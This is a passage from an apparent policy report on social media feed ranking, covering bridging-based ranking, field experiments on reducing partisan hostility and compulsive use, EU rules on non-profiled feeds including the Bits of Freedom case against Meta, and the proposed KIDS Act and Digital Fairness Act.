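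The algorithm classifies a note as helpful only if the note term, i_n, reaches 0.40. An invented example shows why i_n measures approval across viewpoints. Suppose μ is 0.4 and 100 raters of average leniency rate two notes. Ninety belong to one camp (f_u = 1) and ten to the other (f_u = −1).

| | Average from the 90 | Average from the 10 | Overall average | i_n | f_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note liked by both camps | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |
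| Note liked by one camp | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The two notes have the same overall average, but the second note's ratings split by viewpoint. The model fits them as 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1 for the larger camp and 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0 for the smaller one. The note term, i_n, is therefore only 0.1, so the note stays hidden. The first note's ratings don't depend on viewpoint, so all of its extra approval goes into i_n.

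This example ignores a penalty that the real algorithm puts on large values. According to *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026), the algorithm explains as much as it can through viewpoints, and i_n rises only with approval that viewpoints can't explain. The penalty also holds back good notes. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) calculates that it has the same effect as nine extra ratings pulling each note's score towards zero. On that basis, a note whose score would eventually settle at 0.6 needs about 18 ratings to reach 0.40. Of 529,847 notes that failed only the 0.40 test, about a third would pass if they received enough further ratings of the same quality.

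*Two Fault Lines* (2026) notes that X still uses a single viewpoint dimension. If that dimension runs from left to right and most raters are young, a note could pass with the approval of young people in both parties even if every older rater rejected it.

Community Notes ranks only notes, but a platform could rank posts in the feed the same way by fitting the same model to likes or survey answers and using i_n as the V in its formula. An internal Facebook study from 2020 supports the idea, finding that comments with a politically diverse audience tended to be of much higher quality than comments that appealed to one side.

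Bridging addresses division but not compulsive use. A stream of kitten videos may win approval from people on every side and still keep someone watching long after they wanted to sleep. Bridging could also lower the ranking of a true claim because one side dislikes it.

### Three experiments on real feeds

The experiments with the best evidence have mostly targeted political hostility. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) is the final published report of a ten-day test on X. A language model scored each political post for eight signs of hostility or anti-democratic attitudes, such as support for partisan violence, and a post with at least four counted as hostile. In the reduced-exposure group, a browser extension moved an average of 85 such posts a day further down each person's feed. The median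 was 22, so heavy users account for much of that average. The extension deleted nothing, but people in this group saw about 91% less of this material than the control group.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge was a larger and longer experiment. Stray and colleagues held a competition for ranking algorithms, then tested three winners and two algorithms of their own on Facebook, Reddit and X between September 2024 and February 2025. They used a browser extension that could add and delete posts as well as re-order them, and randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of the five algorithms or to the platforms' usual ranking.

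| Algorithm | What it did | Effect on hostility between parties (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, outrage and similar material | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that contradict party stereotypes | Not significant |
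| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | Not significant |
| Add News | Added news from 95 credible sources with varied politics | −0.044 |

Despite their names, none of these algorithms tested bridging as Community Notes practises it. The two "Uprank" versions selected posts with a constructive tone. Diverse Approval came closer, but it used ratings predicted by a language model instead of real ones. The model predicted how an average Democrat and an average Republican would each rate a post from 1 to 5, and the post qualified if both scores were at least 3. The team did not systematically check these scores against real people's opinions, so inaccurate predictions may explain the weak result.

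The third experiment took place on Bluesky, a social network whose open design lets outsiders build their own feeds. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes how William Brady's team randomly assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by engagement, one was chronological, and the third, called "diversified extremity", gave less room to people who post constantly and ranked toxic posts lower and constructive ones higher. The engagement feed contained up to 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and up to nearly 80% more afterwards. The diversified feed consistently showed less toxic material and less outrage than the engagement feed.

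### Attitudes, wellbeing and time spent

The effects on political attitudes are real but small. Piccardi and colleagues compare the 2-degree warming towards the other party that they found on X to three years of change in American opinion. But they measured it the day after the experiment, so the comparison overstates the effect if the warming faded within a week.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge is better evidence on longer-term effects because participants used the new feeds for months. Across all five algorithms, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees, partly because they cooled towards their own side. The combined index of hostility fell by 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. Only 3,739 people completed the final survey. Stray and colleagues also tested ten main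 outcomes, and ten independent tests have a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive at the usual 5% level. The estimates for all five algorithms were in the same direction, which is somewhat reassuring, although the algorithms shared a control group.

On Bluesky, the diversified feed did not significantly change animosity, but it helped users judge more accurately how acceptable others found toxic posts, according to a published summary of *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*.

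A platform-wide change could have larger effects, because it would also reach phone apps, where people do most of their scrolling, and give creators a reason to write differently. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* announces that members of the team behind the Prosocial Ranking Challenge are building GreenEarth, a recommender that Bluesky users could choose. That would test the idea on phones, though only with people who had chosen it.

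The results for wellbeing are weaker. Piccardi and colleagues found that people who saw less hostility reported about 5 points less anger and 4 points less sadness on a 100-point scale while using X, but found no difference after the experiment. Stray and colleagues found no effect on general wellbeing, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes accounted for most of that decline. Both inserted posts from accounts people hadn't chosen to follow, and perhaps people find more political news unpleasant. After the election, however, Bluesky users enjoyed the site more with the diversified feed than with the engagement feed.

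Companies have had similar difficulty. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about its "meaningful social interactions" formula and found no difference in wellbeing between people who had the formula and a group that had gone six months without it. Hiding like counts on Instagram reduced negative social comparison by 2% but did not change general wellbeing. Platform staff report more success with narrow goals, such as protecting teenagers from unwanted contact. None of the three field experiments set out to measure compulsive use, so they are poor evidence on whether a new formula would help people stop scrolling when they want to.

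The five algorithms together reduced daily use of Facebook by 22 seconds and Reddit by 12 seconds, but increased use of X by 19 seconds. Nobody knows why X differed. Accounts of Piccardi and colleagues' experiment conflict. The 2024 version of their paper reports no significant change in time spent, but two articles about the published version, ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart* and The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, say that people with less hostile feeds spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts. ScienceBlog adds that these people reacted to a slightly larger share of the posts they saw.

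### What a different objective costs

Abandoning predicted engagement altogether substantially reduces the time people spend on a platform. When researchers gave Facebook and Instagram users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20% and 10% respectively over three months. Adding other signals to an engagement formula reduces time spent far less, and the reduction may disappear with time. When YouTube marked down "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks, but by three months it was higher than in the comparison group. Facebook ran the reverse experiment by removing some quality signals for a random group of users. Those users saw about 0.4% more posts after a month, but were less active than other users after two years.

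A company could easily miss such gains, because YouTube's change would have looked like a loss in a launch test of one or two weeks. If revenue follows viewing time, a platform with €100 billion in yearly advertising revenue would lose €500 million a year from a 0.5% drop in viewing time, and viewing time might not recover.

Some kinds of engagement seem to predict long-term use better than others. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) examined people who had used a platform on at most one day a week. About 4% of them then became active on at least three days a week for two weeks. Saving posts and engaging deeply with varied material were associated with this change. Several shallower signals stopped predicting it, or predicted the opposite, once the analysis accounted for how many posts people had seen. These are correlations,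 and people who save posts may already be keener users.

Users who keep returning to a platform aren't necessarily glad that they do. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in which a temporary campaign for a social good changed how people behaved. The recommender learned from that behaviour, and the platform became more engaging for some time afterwards. A company would welcome that result, but a user trying to spend less time there might not. We can expect companies to adopt profitable improvements without any law, so regulation matters most where a better feed costs them money.

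### New measures, new ways to cheat

Creators would adapt to any new objective, just as they learned to provoke replies. If a platform uses a language model to reward thoughtful posts, people will write whatever the model rates as thoughtful. Stray and colleagues dropped a classifier for "nuance" because it mostly responded to the length of a comment, so a platform that used it would have rewarded people for writing longer comments.

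Surveys are harder to manipulate because the platform chooses respondents at random, so an organised group can't volunteer its opinions. Bridging systems accept ratings from volunteers, so they need more protection. *Gaming Consensus* (2026), a study of coordinated manipulation of Community Notes, mentions that X looks for groups of people who rate together and waits for more ratings before it settles a note's status.

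Ranking that rewards a reasonable tone should be compared with ranking by engagement, which people already manipulate. Someone who fakes a reasonable tone to reach a wide audience does less damage than someone who starts a fight to reach one, though rewarding tone could also promote calm, well-written falsehoods.

### Who decides what is valuable?

When a company uses surveys to rank posts, it writes the questions and can try different ones until users appear to support what it already wanted to do. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, platform staff report that asking users whether a post angers them often gets significantly different answers from asking whether it would anger others. Former Facebook employees say the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation.

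Language models add their own biases to a ranking. In an experiment in *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (2026), Qwen3.8 sorted a list of items by partisanship more steeply than 4o-mini did. A platform that switched models to save money could unintentionally change the political slant of its feed.

Brady says in Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling* that his feed makes no "top-down decision about content itself" and only evens out whose voices people hear. That is true of its limit on constant posters, but the feed also lowers toxic posts, which required somebody to define toxicity. Engagement ranking involves judgment too, since someone at X decided that a reply is worth ten likes. Whatever the objective, it helps if outsiders can inspect the choice. X publishes the Community Notes algorithm, and *Consensus Stability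 of Community Notes on X* reproduced it.

### Rules that do not choose content

A regulator could require a platform to use something besides engagement without specifying which posts should rank highest. The proposed KIDS Act would take a step in this direction by barring platforms from relying solely on engagement for children's feeds, but that rule alone would be easy to evade. A platform could add predicted user value with a weight of 0.01, and post B would still outscore post A by 0.34 to 0.21.

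A better option would be to regulate how the company measures success. A regulator could set the wording of two or three questions, such as whether people stayed longer than they wanted, and require each large platform to ask a random sample of users. The platform would report the answers separately for minors and for the heaviest users. It would also have to use the answers as guardrail metrics in major ranking tests and keep a comparison group for at least six months, long enough to see a recovery like YouTube's.

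Platforms could also disclose how much engagement they would lose by ranking differently. For post A and post B, a platform would test several values of v, including some well above 0.28, and report how time spent and users' own judgements changed at each one. If a higher weight made many people happier with their feeds and reduced viewing time by 0.5%, the company would have to defend its refusal to use it.

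A limit on repetition could apply to every topic equally, with an exception for topics a user has asked to see. Officials would then not have to draw up a list of suspicious but lawful subjects. Compulsory bridging for political posts would be much harder to justify, because the state would be favouring opinions that the other side can tolerate. A regulator could instead require any platform that uses bridging to publish the method and let researchers test it.

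## User controls and feeds without profiling

Users could also choose a ranking for themselves, so that neither the company nor a regulator has to decide what is valuable. The DSA gives them some power to do so by requiring platforms to explain how their feeds work and requiring the largest to offer a feed that doesn't use profiling. So far, few people seem to use controls they have to find and turn on themselves.

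### What Articles 27 and 38 require

Article 27 requires all but the smallest online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems "in plain and intelligible language" (quoted in DSA Observatory's *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA*). The explanation must cover the most important criteria and why some matter more than others, but it doesn't have to include numbers. A platform can therefore tell users that it considers likes and comments without revealing that a comment counts ten times as much as a like.

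Under Article 27, a platform that offers several ways to rank a feed must let users switch between them at any time, using a control that is easy to reach from the feed. The article doesn't require platforms to create any alternatives, so users can't use it to demand a feed ranked by what they consider worth their time. Article 38, in the text reprinted by Prighter, requires very large platforms to provide at least one option without profiling "for each of their recommender systems". Instagram therefore needs one for its main feed and one for Reels, its short videos.

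A feed without profiling can still rank by engagement. In the earlier example, post B scored 0.34 and post A scored 0.20 because of one user's predicted likes and comments. If the platform instead used average rates for all users, and these matched that user's predicted rates, B would rank above A for everyone. A list of the most-watched videos in the country would probably satisfy Article 38, even with autoplay and infinite scroll. Lawmakers are considering separate off switches for those features. The main benefit of a feed without profiling is that it can't adapt to one person's habit of watching dieting videos. This should help against rabbit holes, but it does much less about posts that provoke everybody.

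### The data protection guidelines

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national privacy regulators. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), adopted on 17 September, state that platforms should present profiled and non-profiled feeds equally, avoid nudging people towards the profiled one and honour their choice. A large blue button for the profiled feed next to a small grey link for the other would presumably fail this standard.

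While someone uses the feed without profiling, the platform should also stop collecting and processing data to profile them. If a user turns profiling off in March and back on in April, the recommender system should resume with the data it had in February. If it also used the viewing history from the month in between, the user would only have postponed the profiling.

EDPB (2026) reports receiving 33 responses to its draft, 18 of them from companies and business associations. The EDPB then clarified that not all recommender systems pose risks and that the ban on profiling concerns profiling for recommendations. This leaves open whether a platform may keep profiling the same person for advertising on another legal basis. Meta had objected that equal presentation and the pause in profiling were "not found in either the DSA or the GDPR". Neither law contains those words, but a right to choose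 is of little use if the company can hide one of the options. The EDPB kept both points.

The EDPB's draft guidelines aren't binding, but they show how privacy regulators are likely to interpret the GDPR, which allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EDPB Issues First Guidelines on the Interplay Between the Digital Services Act* (2025), the draft also said that very large platforms should not use profiled recommendations until a user opts in. Enforcing this would probably matter more than requiring equally prominent buttons for the two options, because most people keep the default setting.

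### Bits of Freedom against Meta

Facebook and Instagram offered a chronological feed but switched users back to the profiled feed after they closed the app. In April 2025 the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom and other organisations complained to the Irish regulator, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. That September, Bits of Freedom took Meta to court in Amsterdam. Bits of Freedom (2025) said Meta hid the option behind a logo and that people who chose it lost direct access to features such as private messages.

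On 2 October 2025 the court found that Meta had breached Articles 27(3) and 38. It gave Meta two weeks to preserve a user's choice when they moved to another section or reopened the app, and to make the option easy to reach on several pages where it was not. It set a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay, up to €5 million. The court reasoned that someone who taps on Reels has not deliberately decided to go back to profiling, and that asking people to choose repeatedly wears them out.

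This reasoning fits the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which people have a reflective and an impulsive side. Someone who turns off profiling in the settings is probably making a considered choice. If the feed resets every time they open the app, they have to repeat that choice each time, often when they are bored or tired. If they had a 90% chance of switching back to the chronological feed each time, they would have only a 35% chance of doing so ten times in a row.

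Meta argued that the order should lapse after the Dutch election on 29 October, and that the changes would take six to twelve months. Fabbri (2026), in *Ineffective by design*, concludes from these arguments that Meta did not intend to comply at all. That goes too far, because lawyers often make alternative arguments that are inconsistent with each other. Still, Meta needed only about three months to make the changes. It released them on 6 January 2026, after an appeal court had suspended the order until the end of the year. It left about 4% of users on the old design until mid-March, saying it was fixing bugs.

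In *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (10 March 2026), the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the order and raised the maximum penalty to €10 million. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. The new maximum is still less than an hour of Meta's revenue. The court said little about what Articles 27 and 38 mean, because Meta had withdrawn its objections on that point and plans to raise them in full proceedings.

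The court rejected Bits of Freedom's objection to the small downward arrow on Instagram, finding it clear enough because people know it opens a menu. It did not consider the features missing from the alternative feed because Bits of Freedom had made no claim about them. It is therefore still open whether a company may make the alternative feed less useful, and this could matter as much as the reset. A user who can't easily reach their messages from that feed has a good reason to switch back, however it ranks posts.

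The headline of Reuters' *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds* (2026) overstates the order, since Meta already offered such feeds. The order covers only users in the Netherlands. Meta has appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court and says the matter belongs to the European Commission and other regulators. Fabbri rejects this as a legal argument, but notes that by July 2026 the Commission had not explained what an acceptable control looks like. Other companies face similar complaints. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, alleged in March that YouTube's option without profiling was counterintuitive and hard to reach.

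### How many people use the controls

Fabbri asks whether people would use better controls if they had them. The Commission wants to know too. In August 2025 it invited bids for research that would cover, among other things, how often people switch to a feed without profiling. For other controls, KGI collected figures from US court documents, mostly from reports by the plaintiffs' experts:

| Control | Share of users |
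|---|---|
| TikTok: daily screen-time reminder, on by default | 77–91% |
| TikTok: screen-time breaks | about 1.5% |
| TikTok: sleep reminders | 0.7–1.8% |
| Instagram: break reminders | 0.4% of teenagers |
| Instagram: parental supervision | 0.38% of young US users |
| Instagram: "Not interested" | 0.029% |

The daily reminder is so common because TikTok turned it on by default in 2023. Defaults have had similar effects in other areas. In a 2019 meta-analysis of 58 studies, Jachimowicz and colleagues found that making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average, roughly enough to move it from 50% to 75%.

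TikTok's own research suggests that lack of demand doesn't explain why people leave these tools off. Between 20% and 59% of users said they wanted more help managing their time, depending on which expert's figure one uses, while only 37% knew the tools existed. One expert counted seven steps to change the settings. In an Instagram survey in nine countries, 38% of respondents felt they had spent more time on the app than they wanted to.

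Even a widely used tool may do very little. Its average effect across all users is

average effect = share who use it × average effect on those who use it

If 1.5% of users turn on a break tool that cuts their use by 30 minutes a day, average use across the platform falls by 0.45 minutes a day. If 85% have a default reminder that cuts their use by 1.5 minutes a day, the average falls by about 1.3 minutes. The reminder reduces total use more, but both averages are small.

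The invented reminder is similar to TikTok's default time limit. According to sealed passages in Kentucky's lawsuit against TikTok, which NPR reported in October 2024, teenagers spent about 108.5 minutes a day on the app before the company introduced the limit and about 107 minutes afterwards. KGI cites a larger effect from TikTok's A/B tests of screen-time tools, about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 at weekends. Ten minutes would be 9% of 108.5 minutes, but only 4% of daily use for someone in the heaviest tenth of teenage users, who spend over four hours a day on the app.

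The tools' design helps explain such small effects. According to Isola, TikTok's user tools are "measured by adoption, not effect". TikTok found that 91% of users watched less than five seconds of its "take a break" videos, so an adoption figure for these videos would mostly count people who skipped them.

Comparing people who use a tool with people who don't does not reliably show the tool's effect, because someone who sets a time limit may already be trying to cut down. An A/B test avoids this problem if it compares everyone assigned to the two groups, including people who turn the tool off.

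Since January 2026, Facebook and Instagram have kept Dutch users' choice of the chronological feed in place, but not that of users in the rest of the EU. Meta could compare the share of people using that feed in the Netherlands and Belgium before and after the change. If Dutch use barely changed, the reset was probably not the main obstacle to using the feed. Researchers could request these figures under Article 40, and a regulator could use them to decide whether extending the Dutch order to other countries would help many people.

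### What happens when ranking is switched off

Few people may choose a chronological feed, but researchers can pay or assign users to try one. Academics working with Meta ran such an experiment during the 2020 US election, with more than 20,000 consenting users on each of Facebook and Instagram. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) report that users given a chronological feed spent less time on both platforms, though some Instagram users seem to have moved part of that time to TikTok and YouTube.

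When feeds were sorted by time, people saw less uncivil material on Facebook, but more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. Sorting by time also favours accounts that post constantly.

The later experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues tested switching both to and from the chronological feed, since 24% of participants already used that feed before the experiment began. The other 76% used the default ranked feed.

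| | Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | X, 2023: ranking turned off | X, 2023: ranking turned on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Over 20,000 on each platform | 3,759 | 1,206 |
| Duration | About three months | About seven weeks | About seven weeks |
| Use of the platform | Time spent fell by 20% (Facebook) and 10% (Instagram) | Engagement fell by 0.06 standard deviations, not significant | Engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations |
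| Political attitudes | No detectable change | No detectable change | Moved 0.12 standard deviations to the right |

The only political effect came from turning ranking on, which the Meta study did not test, so the results conflict less than headlines might suggest. On X, the group that turned ranking off was three times as large as the group that turned it on, so a small sample doesn't explain why only turning it on had an effect.

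The likely explanation is still that people keep following accounts they found through the ranked feed, and Gauthier and colleagues measured how this affects what they see. At the end of the experiment, a chronological feed would have shown 60% more posts from conservative accounts to people who had switched to the ranked feed than to those who had stayed on the chronological one. Turning off the ranked feed can't undo several years of recommendations if users still follow the accounts it recommended. A platform could let users see which accounts they followed because of a recommendation and unfollow them in one step.

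The two studies also measured different things. On X, ranking shifted opinions on issues in the news, such as the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine, but not party loyalty or hostility towards the other party. The platforms differ too, and X's ranking promoted conservative posts at the time. The experiments by Piccardi and colleagues affected hostility between parties, but they did so by moving hostile posts up or down the feed. A chronological feed can still contain many hostile posts.

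Differences in method may explain why use fell more clearly on Meta's platforms. Meta set participants' feeds and measured time spent from its own records. X users had to stay on their assigned feed themselves (85% said they did so always or most of the time) and report their own use. Engagement may not always fall, either. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), which models the effect instead of testing it on users, estimates that a chronological feed reduces engagement by 1.5 retweets per user on average but increases it in about a third of the months studied.

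### The dispute over Meta's emergency measures

Around the 2020 election, Meta temporarily changed Facebook's ranking to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) objected in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the Meta study, which used the ranked feed as its comparison, had not accounted for these changes. The changes reduced misinformation in that feed, so readers could wrongly conclude that Facebook's usual ranking protects people from misinformation better than a chronological feed does.

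Suppose 4% of posts in the chronological feed come from untrustworthy sources, compared with 5% under the usual ranking and 3% under the emergency ranking. A study during the emergency would find that the chronological feed raises exposure to these sources by one percentage point. In an ordinary month, the same study would find that it lowers exposure by one point.

Guess and colleagues defended their study in a published reply, noting their earlier warning that a different algorithm could produce different results. This defence of the experiment is fair, because random assignment still gives a valid comparison with the ranking people actually had. But Bagchi and colleagues are right about how far the result extends. The experiment ran from late September to late December, so the emergency measures affected roughly its second half, and few readers would have known that the comparison feed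 was unusual.

The dispute mainly concerns misinformation, but it could also affect the finding on attitudes, because a milder ranked feed leaves less for the chronological feed to improve. It matters less for compulsive use, where the most relevant result is the fall in time spent. Spending less time does not necessarily improve people's experience, however, and Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on wellbeing from switching feeds in either direction.

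### Letting someone else rank the feed

Users have few options if they can choose only between the company's formula and no personalisation at all. In 2020 a Stanford working group led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama proposed letting users choose outside services, which it called "middleware", to rank or filter their feeds. A newspaper, a university or a parents' group could offer a ranking, and the platform would display posts in that order.

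The argument for letting people choose the service that ranks their feed is partly that no single company would decide what hundreds of millions of people see. A service that earns nothing from viewing time also has no reason to maximise it. And people would pick a service in advance, when they are more likely to consider how they want to spend their evenings.

Bluesky already lets independent operators run custom feeds. When someone opens one, Bluesky gets a list of posts from the feed's operator and displays them. *Paper Skygest* (2026) describes one such feed, which recommends academic papers. Users of that feed were much more likely to like or repost items near the top, so an independent operator also has considerable influence over what people notice.

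The same study shows why privacy is a problem. To count likes within 30 or 60 seconds of someone opening the feed, the feed's builders needed to know who had opened it and when. That may be harmless for academic papers, but a service that filtered posts about depression would learn which users had asked it to. On Facebook, the service might also need to read posts that a user's friends had shared only with friends. The user can agree to this, but the friends have not, and the Cambridge Analytica scandal involved this kind of access.

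Running the outside ranking on the user's phone would keep most of the data away from the operator but would limit the model's size. The platform could instead run the ranking on its own servers and return only the finished feed. The operator would then learn little about individual users, but would have to trust a competitor to run its software faithfully.

Platforms have reasons to resist user controls. In 2021 Facebook threatened legal action against Louis Barclay, a developer whose browser extension emptied people's feeds by unfollowing everyone at once. Ethan Zuckerman, a professor at the University of Massachusetts, sued Meta in 2024 to establish that he could release a similar tool. A judge dismissed the case because Zuckerman had not finished building the tool.

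Outside feed services would also need money. If they sold advertising, they would have the same reason as the platforms to keep people watching, and if they charged a fee, most people would probably stay with the free default. Some users would freely choose services that showed them more hostility towards their political opponents, which would not make politics calmer.

Adoption is probably the hardest problem. Gauthier and colleagues found that about a quarter of the active X users in their sample used a chronological feed, which took one tap on the main screen. These users were somewhat older and more educated than the rest. Choosing among unfamiliar ranking services takes more effort, and a 15-year-old still watching at 1 a.m. is unlikely to make that effort. A screen that asked every user to choose a feed, with the options in random order, would at least reach people who never open the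 settings.

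## Laws that restrict particular design features

A ban on autoplay for children would help a 15-year-old who is still watching at 1 a.m., without requiring them to find a setting or choose a ranking service. Several governments have passed or proposed laws of this kind. The European Commission proposed two in the autumn of 2026: the KIDS Act, which protects minors, and the Digital Fairness Act (DFA), which covers consumers of all ages. Both are still proposals, so no company has to follow them yet. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) notes that the term "addictive design" had never before appeared in the operative provisions of an EU legislative text, which are the parts that create duties.

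### Managing a risk or removing a feature

Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA let a company choose its own safeguards. To establish a breach, the Commission must show that the company assessed a risk badly or that its safeguards don't work. The Commission took two years to reach even a preliminary finding against TikTok. A rule against autoplay is much easier to enforce, because an inspector could open an account registered to a 14-year-old, let a video finish and see whether another one starts.

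But such a rule covers only the features that lawmakers name. A company could replace autoplay with a design that starts the next video at a light touch of the screen. It would pass the inspection even if teenagers watched for just as long, but Article 35 would still require it to reduce the risk.

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors already name specific design features. They explain Article 28 of the DSA, which applies to all online platforms that minors can use, except those run by micro and small companies. Besides the advice on autoplay and endless scrolling, they recommend switching off "streaks" and "ephemeral content" by default (European Audiovisual Observatory, *European Commission publishes guidelines on the protection of minors under the DSA*). A streak counts the consecutive days someone has used a feature and returns to zero after a missed day. Ephemeral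 content disappears after a short time, so users have to check the app often to see it. The guidelines rely on defaults because most users, including young ones, rarely change them (CADE, *EU guidelines on keeping children safe online under the Digital Services Act*). The guidelines aren't binding, and a platform can argue that other measures protect children equally well.

### The KIDS Act

The KIDS Act, proposed on 17 September 2026, would turn part of this advice into law. Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*, describes Article 9, its main provision on addictive design. Companies could not build or run a social network or video platform in a way that is "intended or likely" to make minors use it compulsively or excessively. The article then gives examples:

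- autoplay and endless feeds without meaningful breaks
- notifications designed to pull minors back to the service
- rewards for posting or livestreaming
- mechanisms that make users return regularly or lose benefits, such as streaks

This combines a general standard with a list. The list gives companies clear notice about autoplay, while the general standard could cover a substitute such as the light-touch video player. Because of the word "likely", a regulator would not have to prove that anyone at the company wanted children to use the app compulsively.

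The phrase "meaningful breaks" will probably cause disputes. Most users skipped TikTok's "take a break" videos within seconds. If lawmakers don't specify how long a break must last or whether users can skip it, companies could meet the requirement with an interruption that hardly anyone notices.

The Act would also introduce three age tiers:

- Children under 13 could not have their own accounts. Parents could give them access to child-friendly video services through a tool that the parents control.
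- Those aged 13 and 14 could use a "mini account" that a parent sets up and supervises.
- Teenagers from 15 to 17 could open their own accounts without permission, and Article 9 would still protect them.

Mini accounts would have limited contacts and an hour of screen time a day (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*). American teenagers were spending about 107 minutes a day on TikTok alone, so an hour would be a large cut for many children. But if the limit applies to each service separately, a child with mini accounts on four services could spend four hours a day on them.

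China's experience with video games is a reason for caution about such laws. In 2019 it limited minors to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days. Zendle and colleagues (2023) analysed about 7 billion hours of playing time and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming became less common afterwards. Their data did not separate minors from adults, so they could have missed a reduction among minors. But children may also have evaded the limit by using adults' accounts or playing games that did not enforce it.

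The KIDS Act's design rules would apply to every user unless the platform had established that the person was over 18. Adults whose age the platform couldn't confirm would therefore get the version for minors, without an endless feed or autoplay. Companies would have a strong reason to check ages, because they could restore these features only for confirmed adults. Some adults would have to give up privacy to use them.

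Regulators would enforce the platform rules through the DSA's existing system, with fines of up to 6% of turnover (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s*). The European Parliament and the member states must first approve the proposal. Parliament will probably support Article 9. In an earlier resolution, it recommended banning the most dangerous addictive practices for minors and switching off others by default, including infinite scroll, autoplay and pull-to-refresh.

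### The Digital Fairness Act

The DFA, proposed on 11 November 2026, would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Consumer law protects people's "transactional decisions". Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that under Article 3(3), these would include continuing to use a service. A company that used unfair means to keep someone scrolling could therefore break consumer law even if that person never bought anything.

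Article 17 deals with addictive features. According to Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, it treats autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks and some interactions with AI as features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use. Its main requirement is that users be able to switch such features off. 张 (2026), in *欧盟围堵算法成瘾*, a Chinese press report on the draft, adds that users could also switch off AI features that simulate a relationship to keep people talking, as well as notifications unrelated to their own activity.

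If both proposals became law as written, the main features would work as follows:

| Feature | Under-18s, and users not confirmed as adults (KIDS Act) | Confirmed adults (DFA) |
|---|---|---|
| Autoplay, and endless feeds without meaningful breaks | Prohibited | On until the user switches them off |
| Notifications meant to bring people back | Prohibited | On until the user switches them off |
| Streaks that users lose by staying away | Prohibited | On until the user switches them off |

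The DFA itself contains one default for minors. In video games, paid virtual currencies would be off until a parent approved them.

Article 10 would prohibit online interfaces that are likely to "deceive or manipulate" consumers or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The DSA's similar ban covers only online platforms and excludes practices that consumer or data protection law already covers. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 10 would close this gap by applying to every trader with an online interface. An annex would ban ten specific practices in all circumstances, including fake notifications, deliberately complicated ways to refuse something and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision.

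A false alert about an unread message, sent to bring someone back to an app, would presumably count as a fake notification. It is less clear whether Article 10 would cover feed ranking, because a company could argue that the interface includes only the screen and its buttons, not the formula that chooses the next video.

The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for widespread infringements across the EU. It would investigate them under a separate enforcement regulation that it proposed on the same day, so it could impose these fines only if both laws pass. By 12 November neither Parliament nor the member states had taken a position on the DFA, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026). The DSA took 22 months from proposal to signature. At that pace, lawmakers would sign the DFA in September 2028,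 and companies would have to comply from about October 2029, because the law applies 12 months after entering into force.

### What the €13.7 billion includes

The Commission's impact assessment estimates that the DFA package would prevent €13.7 billion in harm to consumers each year, including the value of lost time. 张 reports that the estimate without lost time is €88.4 billion between 2025 and 2035, or about €8–9 billion a year, which leaves roughly €5–6 billion a year for lost time. At €10 an hour, that would be a little over one hour a year for each person in the EU.

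That is a modest claim for a law about compulsive use, but the Commission's claim about money is bolder. *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off* (Kitson, 2026) puts current losses from problematic digital practices at €10.3 billion a year. If that figure is comparable with the Commission's estimate of the losses the law would prevent, the Commission expects to prevent about 80% of them.

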